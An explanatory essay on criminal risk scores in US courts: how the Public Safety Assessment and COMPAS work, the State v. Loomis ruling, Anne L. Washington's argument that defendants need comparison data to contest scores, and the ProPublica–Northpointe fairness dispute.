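# Anne L. Washington on Risk Assessment and Predictive Sentencing in Criminal Justice

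## What are criminal risk scores, and what has Anne L. Washington said about them?

A criminal risk score is a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to commit a new offence, or to miss a court date, within some period. Courts and corrections departments in the United States get these scores from risk assessment tools, which use statistics to calculate them from facts about the person. Judges mostly see the scores soon after an arrest, when deciding whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail, and after a conviction, when choosing a sentence. Anne L. Washington, a scholar of technology policy at Duke University, has written mainly about sentencing and how a defendant could challenge the prediction.

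### How a tool produces a score

Developers build a risk score from old cases whose outcomes they know. They look for facts associated with an outcome, such as missed court dates, and give each fact points according to how strong the association is. Staff can then look up the same facts for a new defendant, add the points and convert the total to a short scale. Agencies often group the scale into low, medium and high bands, so a judge may see a single word or a bar on a chart without the arithmetic behind it.

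The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool, is the easier of the two main examples to follow, because its arithmetic is public. APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets it out; APPR is an initiative that helps courts use the tool. The nine factors are:

- age at arrest
- a violent current charge
- another charge already pending
- past misdemeanour convictions
- past felony convictions
- past violent convictions
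- missed court dates in the last two years
- older missed court dates
- an earlier sentence to incarceration

These factors count towards three separate totals, with four used for missing court, seven for a new arrest, and five for a new violent arrest (some of them in combination, such as a violent charge against someone aged 20 or under). A pending charge adds to all three totals, while age does not affect the one for missing court. Staff convert the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6, and the third to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. The judge then compares the results with a local policy that matches scores to release conditions, so the same score can lead to different conditions in different counties.

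Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, created the PSA in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Only about half of those cases were usable, APPR explains, because in the rest the person had stayed in jail or the records were incomplete. This limits the tool. Nobody can observe whether someone who stayed in jail would have come to court, so the tool is based only on people whom judges had decided to release.

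COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe (now Equivant), draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) gives the best public description of how a court encounters it. A COMPAS report shows three bars, each scored from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general recidivism (reoffending) and violent recidivism. A separate part covers needs such as housing, employment and treatment for substance abuse. COMPAS produces the scores by comparing the defendant with a group of people who have similar records. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, so neither the judge nor the defendant can recalculate the scores.

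Judges also use scores for different purposes in the two settings. Before trial, the defendant is still legally innocent, and the judge needs to know whether they will return to court and stay out of trouble until then. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe the options as release without conditions, release with conditions, money bail or detention, and note that judges often choose quickly and with little information. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) restricts the PSA to this stage, for adults whom police have arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open. At sentencing, guilt is settled and the judge has several aims, including punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation. The chance of a future crime is relevant to only some of these.

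### How widely courts use them

The national counts are old or undated, and they measure different things. Liu and colleagues report, based on a 2019 survey, that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use pretrial tools. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports that about one third of counties use them. These figures can both be right, since a third of counties can hold most of the population. The campaign database behind that article, Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, lists 11 entire states and 178 more counties that use one of a few common tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Lu's student article *Predicting Future Criminals* (2025) quotes a figure of "over 60 jurisdictions", which looks far too low compared with the other counts.

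Pretrial use has continued. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025) write in *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* that criminal legal systems are increasingly adopting such tools. In 2025, researchers tested the PSA across New Mexico for the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* covers validation studies of four pretrial tools. New Jersey has required its judges to consider a score since 2017, when it nearly ended cash bail.

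States that use risk assessments at sentencing are harder to count. The Wisconsin opinion has a list, but it dates from 2016. By then, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and others had passed laws to put risk assessments before sentencing judges, while states such as Indiana and Louisiana allowed them without requiring them. The US Justice Department's state-by-state map, in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, covers six decision points from pretrial to probation, but not sentencing.

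### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car during the shooting. Loomis denied any role in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement the other counts were dismissed but "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

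A corrections officer then prepared a presentence investigation report, the background file that a judge reads before sentencing, and attached a COMPAS assessment. Loomis scored high on all three bars. The report included an instruction that risk scores were not meant to be used to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nonetheless told the judge that the scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence", and cited even the pretrial bar, although the pretrial stage was over. The judge gave three reasons for ruling out probation: the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years.

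Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and gave three arguments that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, although defendants in Wisconsin have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. It said he could have corrected any errors there or argued that other facts showed the score to be wrong. The court conceded that he could not examine the calculation itself.

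He also argued that the court had relied on a score built from group data instead of giving him an individualized sentence. The justices agreed that this would be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but not if it was one factor among several and the judge could disagree with it.

The last argument concerned gender, and the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis contended that the formula counted being male as a risk factor; the state replied that the software only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate and that, in any case, Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which might have suited this complaint better.

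So Loomis lost, in July 2016, and the sentence stood. But the court attached limits. Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat it as the deciding factor on whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

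- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can pick out high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population.
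- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, to guide treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These limits do not obviously fit the facts of the case, because the trial judge had named the risk assessment as a reason to rule out probation. The court relied on the judge's later statement, at a hearing on Loomis's motion, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. Such a statement is very hard for a defendant to disprove.

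Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, also titled *State v. Loomis*, took this as a sign that the written warnings would fail. The warnings call for scepticism without specifying how much, and people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it. The comment relied on general psychology research, not a test of Wisconsin judges, so its conclusion is a prediction, though a plausible one.

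### Washington's statements

Washington came to the case as a specialist in government records. She has degrees in computer science and library science and worked for years at the Congressional Research Service. According to her Berkman Klein Center profile, she also built legislative information systems in Congress. Most of the publications on Duke University's *Anne L Washington* page are about public-sector data, including legislative websites, file formats, and the reuse of open government data. Only one title there concerns criminal justice. She told Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, which she joined in 2025, that she had at first thought the movement for algorithmic accountability was a distraction. She changed her mind after a conversation at a privacy event, where her peers described smooth experiences with technology that she had not shared.

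Washington gave her earliest talk with some bearing on criminal risk scores during her 2016–2017 fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. She spoke about the risks of efficiency and optimisation, and about the lack of a common language between technologists and policy makers. Her argument was about data science in government generally, and Data & Society's summary of the talk doesn't mention courts.

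She addressed Loomis directly on 11 February 2018, at a technology policy conference at the University of Colorado Law School. In her slides, which are included in Silicon Flatirons' *Algorithmic Accountability*, she asked "Can you argue with an algorithm?" One slide uses a line from the Loomis opinion, in which the justices recalled an earlier ruling that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, explain or supplement a presentence report. Washington asked what happens to that principle when an algorithm produces the report. She answered that the defence could do none of these things without comparative data, meaning other people's scores to compare with the defendant's. She also counted nearly 230 publications, in about a year and a half, that cited the main documents or data in the dispute between Northpointe and the news organisation ProPublica over racial bias in COMPAS.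 Another speaker on the panel, Ellen Goodman, covered the PSA in her slides.

The talk grew into Washington's one law article on the subject, *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (2017), in volume 17 of the Colorado Technology Law Journal. Duke gives the year as 2017, which is probably too early, since the manuscript record for Washington (2019) still listed the article as accepted for publication in February 2019. In the article, she faults the Loomis court for looking at the data that went into COMPAS and ignoring the computation, and proposes "data science reasoning" as a way for lawyers to dispute both. In April 2019 the Wisconsin State Public Defender told defence lawyers in a short post, *How to argue with the COMPAS Algorithm* (2019), that Washington had "done the hard work for you". Vogeler summarised the article for the legal site FindLaw in *Can You Win an Argument With an Algorithm?*

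After that, Washington returned to prediction in general. *Ethical Data Science* (Washington, 2023) follows predictions of every kind through what she calls a supply chain, from gathering data to using the results. One chapter title, "Optimize: data science reasoning", shows the book's link to her earlier work. Her September 2019 testimony to a House task force was about identity in financial services, according to Duke University's listing, so it is not evidence of her views on sentencing. She sits on the board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, but board membership alone does not make its positions hers.

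Washington's work on criminal justice therefore consists of one talk and one article, both about COMPAS at sentencing, and a more general book. Neither the talk nor the article's abstract mentions the PSA or any other pretrial tool by name. Her argument may well apply to bail hearings, but others would have to make that case, and they would need some care because the PSA's weights are public, whereas Northpointe keeps those of COMPAS secret.

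## What can a score based on groups say about one person?

Washington's criticism of the Loomis ruling rests on her view that a risk score compares a defendant with other people and means little to anyone who cannot see the comparison group. She made this argument in a few slides of her 2018 Silicon Flatirons talk. Most of the slides have only a question and some numbers, so the steps between them are partly inferred.

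### The missing number

Washington begins with the question "Who will commit crime?", which nobody can answer about a particular person in advance. On the next slide she changes it to who is *likely* to commit crime, which statisticians can answer, but only by looking at other people.

Washington then shows twelve scores in two rows, 3 5 1 4 2 8 and 9 3 4 7 1 2, and asks who *was* a threat to public safety. The past tense fits, because any such tool is built from old cases. On the next slide she replaces the 8 with a question mark and asks whether we can predict new scores.

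The question mark seems to stand for the new defendant. Anyone who can see the whole set knows that an 8 would be the second-highest of the twelve scores, and could ask why someone with a similar record got a 4. A defendant who sees only their own 8 can't make these comparisons. Judges see scores in many cases, and Washington concludes that the court has "additional information".

This exaggerates the gap a little, because a COMPAS score is already a rank. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied 16,303 probation cases from 2009 and found that each of the ten scores generally covered about a tenth of them. So a defendant who knows how the scale works can tell that an 8 is higher than the scores of roughly 70% of the comparison group, though not who is in that group.

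The judge may not know either. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that sentencing courts had no idea whether COMPAS was comparing people with a population from Wisconsin, New York or California. The agency that bought the tool probably has the advantage. Washington comes close to this view when she argues that the agency is in the best position to justify how one person's assessment fits the algorithm.

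### Choosing the comparison group

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as high risk and police arrest 600 of them again within two years. On that evidence, a new defendant with the same rating has a 60% chance of rearrest. But the other 400 people had the same rating too, so nobody can tell from the rating whether this defendant will be rearrested.

Now suppose the local court follows up 1,000 of its own high scorers and finds that police rearrested 450. The defendant's figure falls from 60% to 45%, although nothing about the defendant has changed. Both counts can be correct. The local count is probably the better guide because policing and supervision differ from place to place, but a judge who had seen only the 60% figure would have no reason to doubt that figure.

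The invented 60% is close to a real figure. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen (2021) cites ProPublica's audit of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where about 61% of the people rated high risk were arrested again. Of those rated high risk for violent crime, only 20% were arrested for a new violent crime. Loomis also scored high on the violence bar, and a judge who knew that figure might have read his score differently.

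In the invented case, only the rearrest rate behind the rating changes, but with COMPAS, a different comparison group can change the score itself. According to the COMPAS *FAQ Document*, each agency picks its group when it sets up the software, with guidance from Northpointe. The options include people in prison, people in jail, people under community supervision, and a mixture of all three.

Wisconsin used the mixed group, which is described in a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained through a records request. The group consisted of 7,381 cases from 2004 and 2005 in New York, Michigan, Ohio, Georgia, Wyoming and California. The answer to Thompson's question is therefore that the group included New York and California, but not Wisconsin.

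The draft also compares this group, which included both people under community supervision and people in prison, with Wisconsin assessments from 2012 and 2013. As one would expect, people under community supervision in Wisconsin scored lower than the mixed group, and people in prison scored higher. If Wisconsin ranked people on probation only against one another, many of their scores would go up, because the higher-scoring prisoners would no longer be in the comparison. Prisoners' scores would tend to fall if they were ranked only against other prisoners.

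The draft is rough (the numbers of men and women in one column add up to far more than the stated total), but it sensibly recommends that Wisconsin compare its offenders with earlier Wisconsin offenders. It is also good evidence for Washington's view, because a defendant could check every fact on the form and still not know that an administrative choice had changed the score.

### Risk and need

Washington includes a slide on needs assessment with the question "Who needs help to succeed?" A risk score ranks people by how likely they are to cause harm, which encourages the court to restrict those with the highest scores, while a needs assessment sorts people by what might help them. An agency could reach very different decisions about the same person, using the same file, depending on which method it chose.

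The contrast between risk and needs scores is less clear in practice. COMPAS also ranks needs against a comparison group, so a needs score has the same problem of interpretation. Some facts are also used in both parts. For example, Northpointe's guide lists substance abuse among the inputs to the risk scores, while the needs part treats it as something to address.

A needs score doesn't always lead to help, either. At Loomis's sentencing, the prosecutor relied on needs as well as risk, citing "the high risk and the high needs of the defendant". Loomis challenged only the risk part on appeal, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court didn't have to decide whether a prosecutor may use needs this way. Washington's distinction is therefore about how the court uses an assessment, and asking about needs on the form doesn't determine that.

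### People on one scale

In her 2023 book, Washington advises caution for the more general reason that people are hard to compare. She uses the sociologist Wendy Espeland's term *commensuration* for representing different things with a common metric. We do this with money when we price a sandwich and a house in the same currency. We can't easily do it with friendships, because each has a value of its own.

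A risk score puts people with different histories on a common scale. One defendant may have a long record of minor thefts and another a single serious conviction at 18, yet both may score 7. The court can compare them quickly, but the score doesn't show how their histories differ. Washington argues that sorting people into groups by their behaviour always has social consequences, even when analysts do it correctly, because those with power can use the differences to coerce. She adds that calculations that work smoothly for the majority may be useless for everyone else, and that organisations often impose them anyway for convenience.

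These claims cover prediction of every kind, including in shops and insurance companies, and the book's introduction doesn't support them with evidence about sentencing. But the Wisconsin draft contains a small example that fits. Native Americans made up 4.2% of the state's community supervision sample, or roughly 740 assessments. The table gives no figure for them in the six-state group, where they may be part of the 3.2% labelled "other". The comparison group therefore offered little basis for showing that COMPAS scored them well, though this doesn't prove that it scored them badly. The title of Washington's chapter on comparison, "No comparison without representation", applies almost literally here.

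This argument is more defensible if it only requires whoever builds a common scale for people to show that it works for those at its edges. If it ruled out such scales altogether, it would also rule out sentencing guidelines, school grades and most of medicine. Washington doesn't go that far, since she says in the same book that prediction can serve the public interest.

### Group evidence as one factor

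The Wisconsin justices accepted much of this, as the warning they required about group data shows. They also repeated an example from the state's corrections department: a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without ever having committed a violent offence.

The court answered that a judge has other evidence. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a score in about 10% of cases, where the tool can't detect something about the person. The court expected judges to use similar discretion. On this view, a score makes a sentence more individual because it adds to what the judge knows.

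Group data can be informative about a person. DCJS found that rearrest rates rose with each step up the COMPAS scale, so a judge who knows that someone scored 9 rather than 2 has learned something about that person's risk of rearrest. Thompson compared the scores with car insurance, where companies identify risk among groups of drivers. But an insurer covers thousands of drivers, so its mistakes can average out, while a judge is sentencing one person, who doesn't benefit from the scores being accurate on average.

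The court's answer also leaves open how much weight a judge should give the score. A spare slide at the end of Washington's talk raises the possibility that a score conflicts with other indicators, and the next slide quotes the rule that a sentence needs "an explained judicial reasoning process". A judge would struggle to explain why a score outweighs a steady job, for example, without knowing whether the tool has already counted the job. The same problem arises when the score and the other evidence agree. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, yet the trial judge listed Loomis's history and his risk assessment as separate reasons for refusing probation. The judge may have counted some of the same facts twice.

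Other courts have been stricter about group evidence. Jorgensen describes *United States v. Shonubi*, in which a trial court had to estimate how much heroin a man had smuggled over eight trips. Prosecutors offered statistics on the amounts officers had seized from other smugglers at the same airport. In 1997 a federal appeals court sent the case back for resentencing because the figures concerned drug trafficking generally and not Shonubi. The parallel with risk scores is imperfect, because specific evidence could in principle have proved how much heroin he smuggled, but nobody can have such evidence of a future crime.

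### Judges also predict from groups

A judge without a score would still make predictions. The law professor Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that all prediction, human or statistical, projects the past forward. She compares an algorithm to a precise mirror and a judge's intuition to a cloudy one. Her subject is racial inequality, but her point also applies to whether people are treated as individuals. A judge who thinks that young men with a certain sort of record usually end up back in court is also reasoning from a group, made up of the cases the judge happens to remember.

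I think this defeats the broad objection, since ruling out reasoning from groups would also rule out the judge's hunch that would replace the score. Washington's narrower claim about comparison data is stronger, because someone could describe a tool's comparison group and give the data to a lawyer, which isn't possible with the defendants a judge remembers.

Mayson's proposal is close to Washington's slide on needs. She wants courts and agencies to respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible, and she thinks algorithms could help find the people who need it. But she would keep the risk score and change the response to it. Her approach deals more directly with what happened at Loomis's sentencing, where the prosecution used his high needs against him. She also argues that if the available data can't fairly measure the risk of serious crime, the state has no basis for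 using predictions of it to coerce anyone.

### A fair share of the burdens

Jorgensen agrees that a score measures how often something happened among similar people, however well its developers clean the data. She asks what exactly is wrong with using it. Critics usually say this violates a right to be "treated as an individual", but it isn't obvious what that right protects.

In her view, it can't simply be a right to personalised treatment, because a tool with many variables can tailor a sentence more finely than a judge working with broad categories. Another candidate is the right to be presumed law-abiding until one's own conduct shows otherwise. This explains why police shouldn't treat someone as a suspect because of statistics. But a conviction defeats the presumption, so that right doesn't help a defendant like Loomis.

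She proposes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of the law. Wrongdoing by some people doesn't justify imposing extra costs on others who resemble them. A court may still use statistics, but each factor in a prediction has to meet three conditions:

- People must be able to control the factor through their own choices.
- The public must be able to know that the factor counts, clearly enough to criticise or change its use.
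- If the factor imposes extra burdens that people cannot avoid, the same people must get benefits that outweigh them.

Jorgensen's account rules out reading Washington as saying that comparing people is wrong in itself. It also strengthens Washington's objection that people can't work out how an algorithm ranked them without knowing why it put them in a certain group and what criteria control the ranking. For Jorgensen, this knowledge matters because people who don't know what counts against them can't avoid it or campaign to change it.

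But Jorgensen asks for much more than disclosure. The PSA's public weights largely meet her transparency condition, but the tool counts age at arrest, which she would exclude because nobody can control it. She would also exclude neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police, because using them further burdens people who are already disadvantaged. She admits that the remaining factors may not predict well enough to be worth using. Her conditions would rule out the most common uses of these tools for bail and street crime, even if every defendant could see the whole comparison group.

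## Who bears the cost when a score is wrong?

A risk score can be wrong in two ways, which harm different people. A false positive is someone with a high-risk score who doesn't reoffend. A judge who acts on the score may jail that person to prevent a crime they would not have committed. A false negative is someone with a low-risk score who does reoffend, which harms any victims of the new crime.

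Even a short detention before trial can do the defendant serious harm. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* lists strained family ties, trouble at work and pressure to plead guilty regardless of innocence. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can later show that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A crime committed by a released defendant leaves a victim and a police report, so judges have more reason to fear false negatives, where someone rated low risk commits a crime after release.

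Some of the preference for false positives over false negatives is deliberate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. An agency that accepted a ratio of 15 would be willing to wrongly detain up to 15 people to avoid missing one reoffender.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

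In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS's mistakes for Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The main comparison covered 7,214 people.

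ProPublica treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk". (The 61% rearrest rate mentioned earlier therefore includes people with medium scores.)

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share of higher-risk scorers who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

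ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have a lower-risk score.

Northpointe replied that the proper test was in the third row. A higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and this is the figure a judge can use, because nobody knows when deciding a case who will reoffend. ProPublica's figures matter more to a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know the chance of being jailed anyway.

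Northpointe also objected to one of ProPublica's models, which the table doesn't depend on. It said the model made COMPAS look less accurate by including people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the model takes time into account.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious mistake in how ProPublica put together its two-year data. The mistake raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. However, the percentages in the third row are probably too high.

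### How both sides could be right

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group 500 people reoffend, and in the second 300 do. In each group, the tool gives a high score to 70% of the people who reoffend, and 70% of the people with high scores reoffend.

In the first group, 500 people get high scores, of whom 350 reoffend and 150 don't. In the second, 300 people get high scores, of whom 210 reoffend and 90 don't. The tool treats the groups equally by Northpointe's test, because 70% of the people with high scores reoffend in each group. But 500 people in the first group don't reoffend, and 150 of them get high scores, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group, 700 people don't reoffend, and 90 of them get high scores, a rate of 13%.

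Chouldechova shows that this is unavoidable with a formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In the example, PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p. The first term is 1 for the first group and 3/7 for the second. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

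She also calculates how the gap would affect sentences under a simple policy that gives everyone with a high score the maximum and everyone else the minimum. The average difference in sentence between two groups of non-reoffenders is the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With sentences of one and three years, the Broward rates would give Black defendants who would not reoffend about five extra months on average.

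An agency could require equal false positive rates, but only with a trade-off. Suppose it wanted a rate of 13% in both groups and still wanted to flag 350 reoffenders in the first. It could then wrongly flag only about 64 people there, so a high score would mean an 85% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 70% chance in the second. The tool would also have to become much more accurate for the first group.

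The agency could more easily raise the cutoff for the first group, but it would then miss more of that group's reoffenders. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove that if false positive rates must be equal, the best rule for public safety generally uses different cutoffs by race. For example, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4, but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Without that requirement, the best rule uses one cutoff for everyone. Picard, Watkins and colleagues, in *Beyond the Algorithm*, argue that race-specific models would probably violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

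### Washington's reading of the dispute

In her Silicon Flatirons talk, after counting the publications on this dispute, Washington concluded that "fairness requires interpretation". She cited a 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a score cannot, in general, satisfy three reasonable tests of fairness at once, and inferred that there is "no mathematical ideal choice".

She is right about this. The formula describes the trade-off, but somebody still has to decide whether a score should mean the same thing for every group or people who stay out of trouble should face the same risk of a false alarm whatever their group. She doesn't say in her slides which she would choose.

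Choosing a cutoff also requires a judgement about costs. HRDAG's example is a defendant with a 20% chance of missing court, whom one county might detain and another release. Corbett-Davies and colleagues express this judgement as a rule for detaining people when their chance of committing a violent crime exceeds *c*, the cost of one detention measured in violent crimes prevented. Setting *c* at 0.2 means accepting five detentions to prevent one violent crime. Their basic model uses the same *c* for everyone, although a parent with a job may lose far more from a month in jail than someone without either. They note that *c* could vary between people, but that individual costs are hard to estimate.

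Washington's slide also cites a finding that it is impossible to maximise accuracy and fairness at the same time. Even so, leaving some data out of a risk assessment can make it fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) found that adding neighbourhood data to a risk assessment in Broward County hardly improved its predictions but substantially widened the gaps in false positive rates by race and economic status.

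The reoffending rates are also open to question, because the tools measure reoffending by arrests. Mayson separates two possible reasons for racial differences in crime data: differences in law enforcement and in how often people commit crimes. If police make more arrests in one neighbourhood for the same conduct, some people who would count as false positives elsewhere count as correct predictions there, and equal PPV would not reveal this.

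### Whose interests do ethics codes protect?

Washington returned to COMPAS briefly in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (Washington and Kuo, 2020), a paper about the ethics codes that technology companies and professional associations write for themselves. Washington and Kuo borrow a question from the sociologist Howard Becker, who argued that people at the top of an institution get more of a hearing than those below them. They write that a corrections department may buy COMPAS for efficiency and public safety, while a low-risk person from a neighbourhood with many arrests may get the wrong score and go to jail for the sake of that safety. This is the closest Washington comes to saying directly who is harmed by a false positive. She and Kuo offer the example as an illustration and give no data on how often it happens.

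Washington and Kuo analysed 15 codes, five from companies and ten from associations, and Kuo interviewed 30 community organisers and activists. The words "consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the company codes but only 27 times in the association codes, although the two sets were similar in length. Washington and Kuo concluded that the companies had confused customers with society as a whole in their codes. The codes were also vague about who was responsible for harm.

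Applying the study to risk scores is an inference, but a fairly direct one. Northpointe's customer is the agency that buys COMPAS. A defendant doesn't choose the product and can't switch to another, so a code that promises to serve customers well offers the defendant little. However, Northpointe was not among the five companies in the study, and a word count can't show how any company behaves.

### The work of putting mistakes right

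In her 2023 book, Washington extends the argument from mistakes to the work of correcting them. An agency may call a system efficient because it saves staff time, even when it leaves members of the public to find its errors, collect documents and argue with officials. Washington wants measures of efficiency to include this work, which researchers call administrative burden.

Washington proposes an equivalent of the Paperwork Reduction Act for algorithms. Under that law, US federal agencies have to estimate how much time their forms will take the public to complete and get approval before using them. She suggests a similar policy could track feedback from people affected by predictions, so that regulators and advocates could check whether a system saves as much as its owner claims.

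Her main case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme launched in 2016 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The government compared what people had told the welfare agency with income data from the tax office. Moynihan explains in *Robodebt* that the scheme assumed people had a steady income. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six, spreading that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have been earning while on benefits and to owe money back.

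The scheme also treated recipients who didn't respond as having accepted the debt. Those who did respond had to disprove it without being told how the government had calculated it. Washington writes that the scheme wrongly accused 700,000 people over three years, and that the welfare office cut staff just as the number of exceptional cases was growing. By her account, the government eventually owed more in damages than it had recovered. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes the same pattern in other countries, where fraud-detection systems have wrongly accused thousands of people and have not produced the promised savings.

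Part of Washington's proposal could also apply to courts, though her outline doesn't mention them. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court told Loomis that he could have corrected the 21 answers about his record, it left the checking to him. A defendant whose file includes someone else's conviction has to notice it, get the right record and persuade an official to recalculate the score, possibly from jail. Such mix-ups do happen. In a sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75% of its own record matches were wrong because of errors in names or dates of birth, though this isn't an error rate for COMPAS. A paperwork rule could require agencies to publish how many people dispute their scores, how long each correction takes and how often the score changes. State courts would need state rules, since the existing Act covers only federal agencies.

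The comparison with Robodebt doesn't hold for most false positives. Robodebt's claims were about past income, so a payslip could disprove them, but no document can prove that a defendant won't reoffend. Someone with an accurate file and a misleading score has nothing to correct, so a count of corrections would miss them. Finding these people requires a follow-up study like ProPublica's, which can identify them only among defendants the court released.

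### Do judges do better without a score?

Judges make both kinds of mistake without any tool, so a score's errors should be compared with theirs. Washington's slides don't cover the errors judges make on their own.

Picard and colleagues tried to estimate this for New York City. They built a tool purely for research, using nine factors including criminal history, current charge, age and gender, and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in 2015. Its highest-risk category was about equally reliable for each group. Within two years, 72% of the Black defendants in that category, 71% of the Hispanic defendants and 70% of the white defendants were arrested again. The researchers then calculated who would have been detained under several rules. In the table, "wrongly detained" is the percentage of people with no new arrest who would have been detained.

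| Rule | Detained (Black / Hispanic / white) | Wrongly detained (Black / Hispanic / white) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% / 25% / 22% | 21% / 17–19% / 15–17% |
| Everyone in the top two risk categories | 37% / 29% / 18% | 23% / 17% / 10% |
| Only the top category | 22% / 16% / 10% | 10% / 7% / 3% |
| Top two categories, but only with a violent felony or domestic violence charge | 13% / 14% / 13% | unclear |

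The first row gives ranges because the study's text and chart disagree. The last entry is "unclear" because the published figures can't be right. The published rate for white defendants is 14%, but this rule detains only some of the people in the second row, where the rate is 10%.

The same tool could produce worse or better results than the judges did, depending on how it was used. Detaining the top two categories would have hurt Black defendants and helped white ones. Detaining only the top category would have reduced wrongful detention for everyone, but Black defendants would still have been wrongfully detained at about three times the rate of white defendants. Adding the charge requirement nearly removed the racial gap in detention.

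Picard and colleagues didn't publish the matching figures for false negatives, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. Detaining only the top category would have jailed about a third fewer people than the judges did. It would have held about 35% of the people who were later arrested again, compared with roughly 40% under the judges' decisions. Many would accept that trade-off, but the extra people released would include some who went on to harm someone.

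The comparison is also not quite fair to the judges. New York law barred them from considering public safety, so the study evaluates them on a prediction they weren't supposed to make. They already had a score for the risk of missing court. The simulated rules also assume that judges would always follow the tool.

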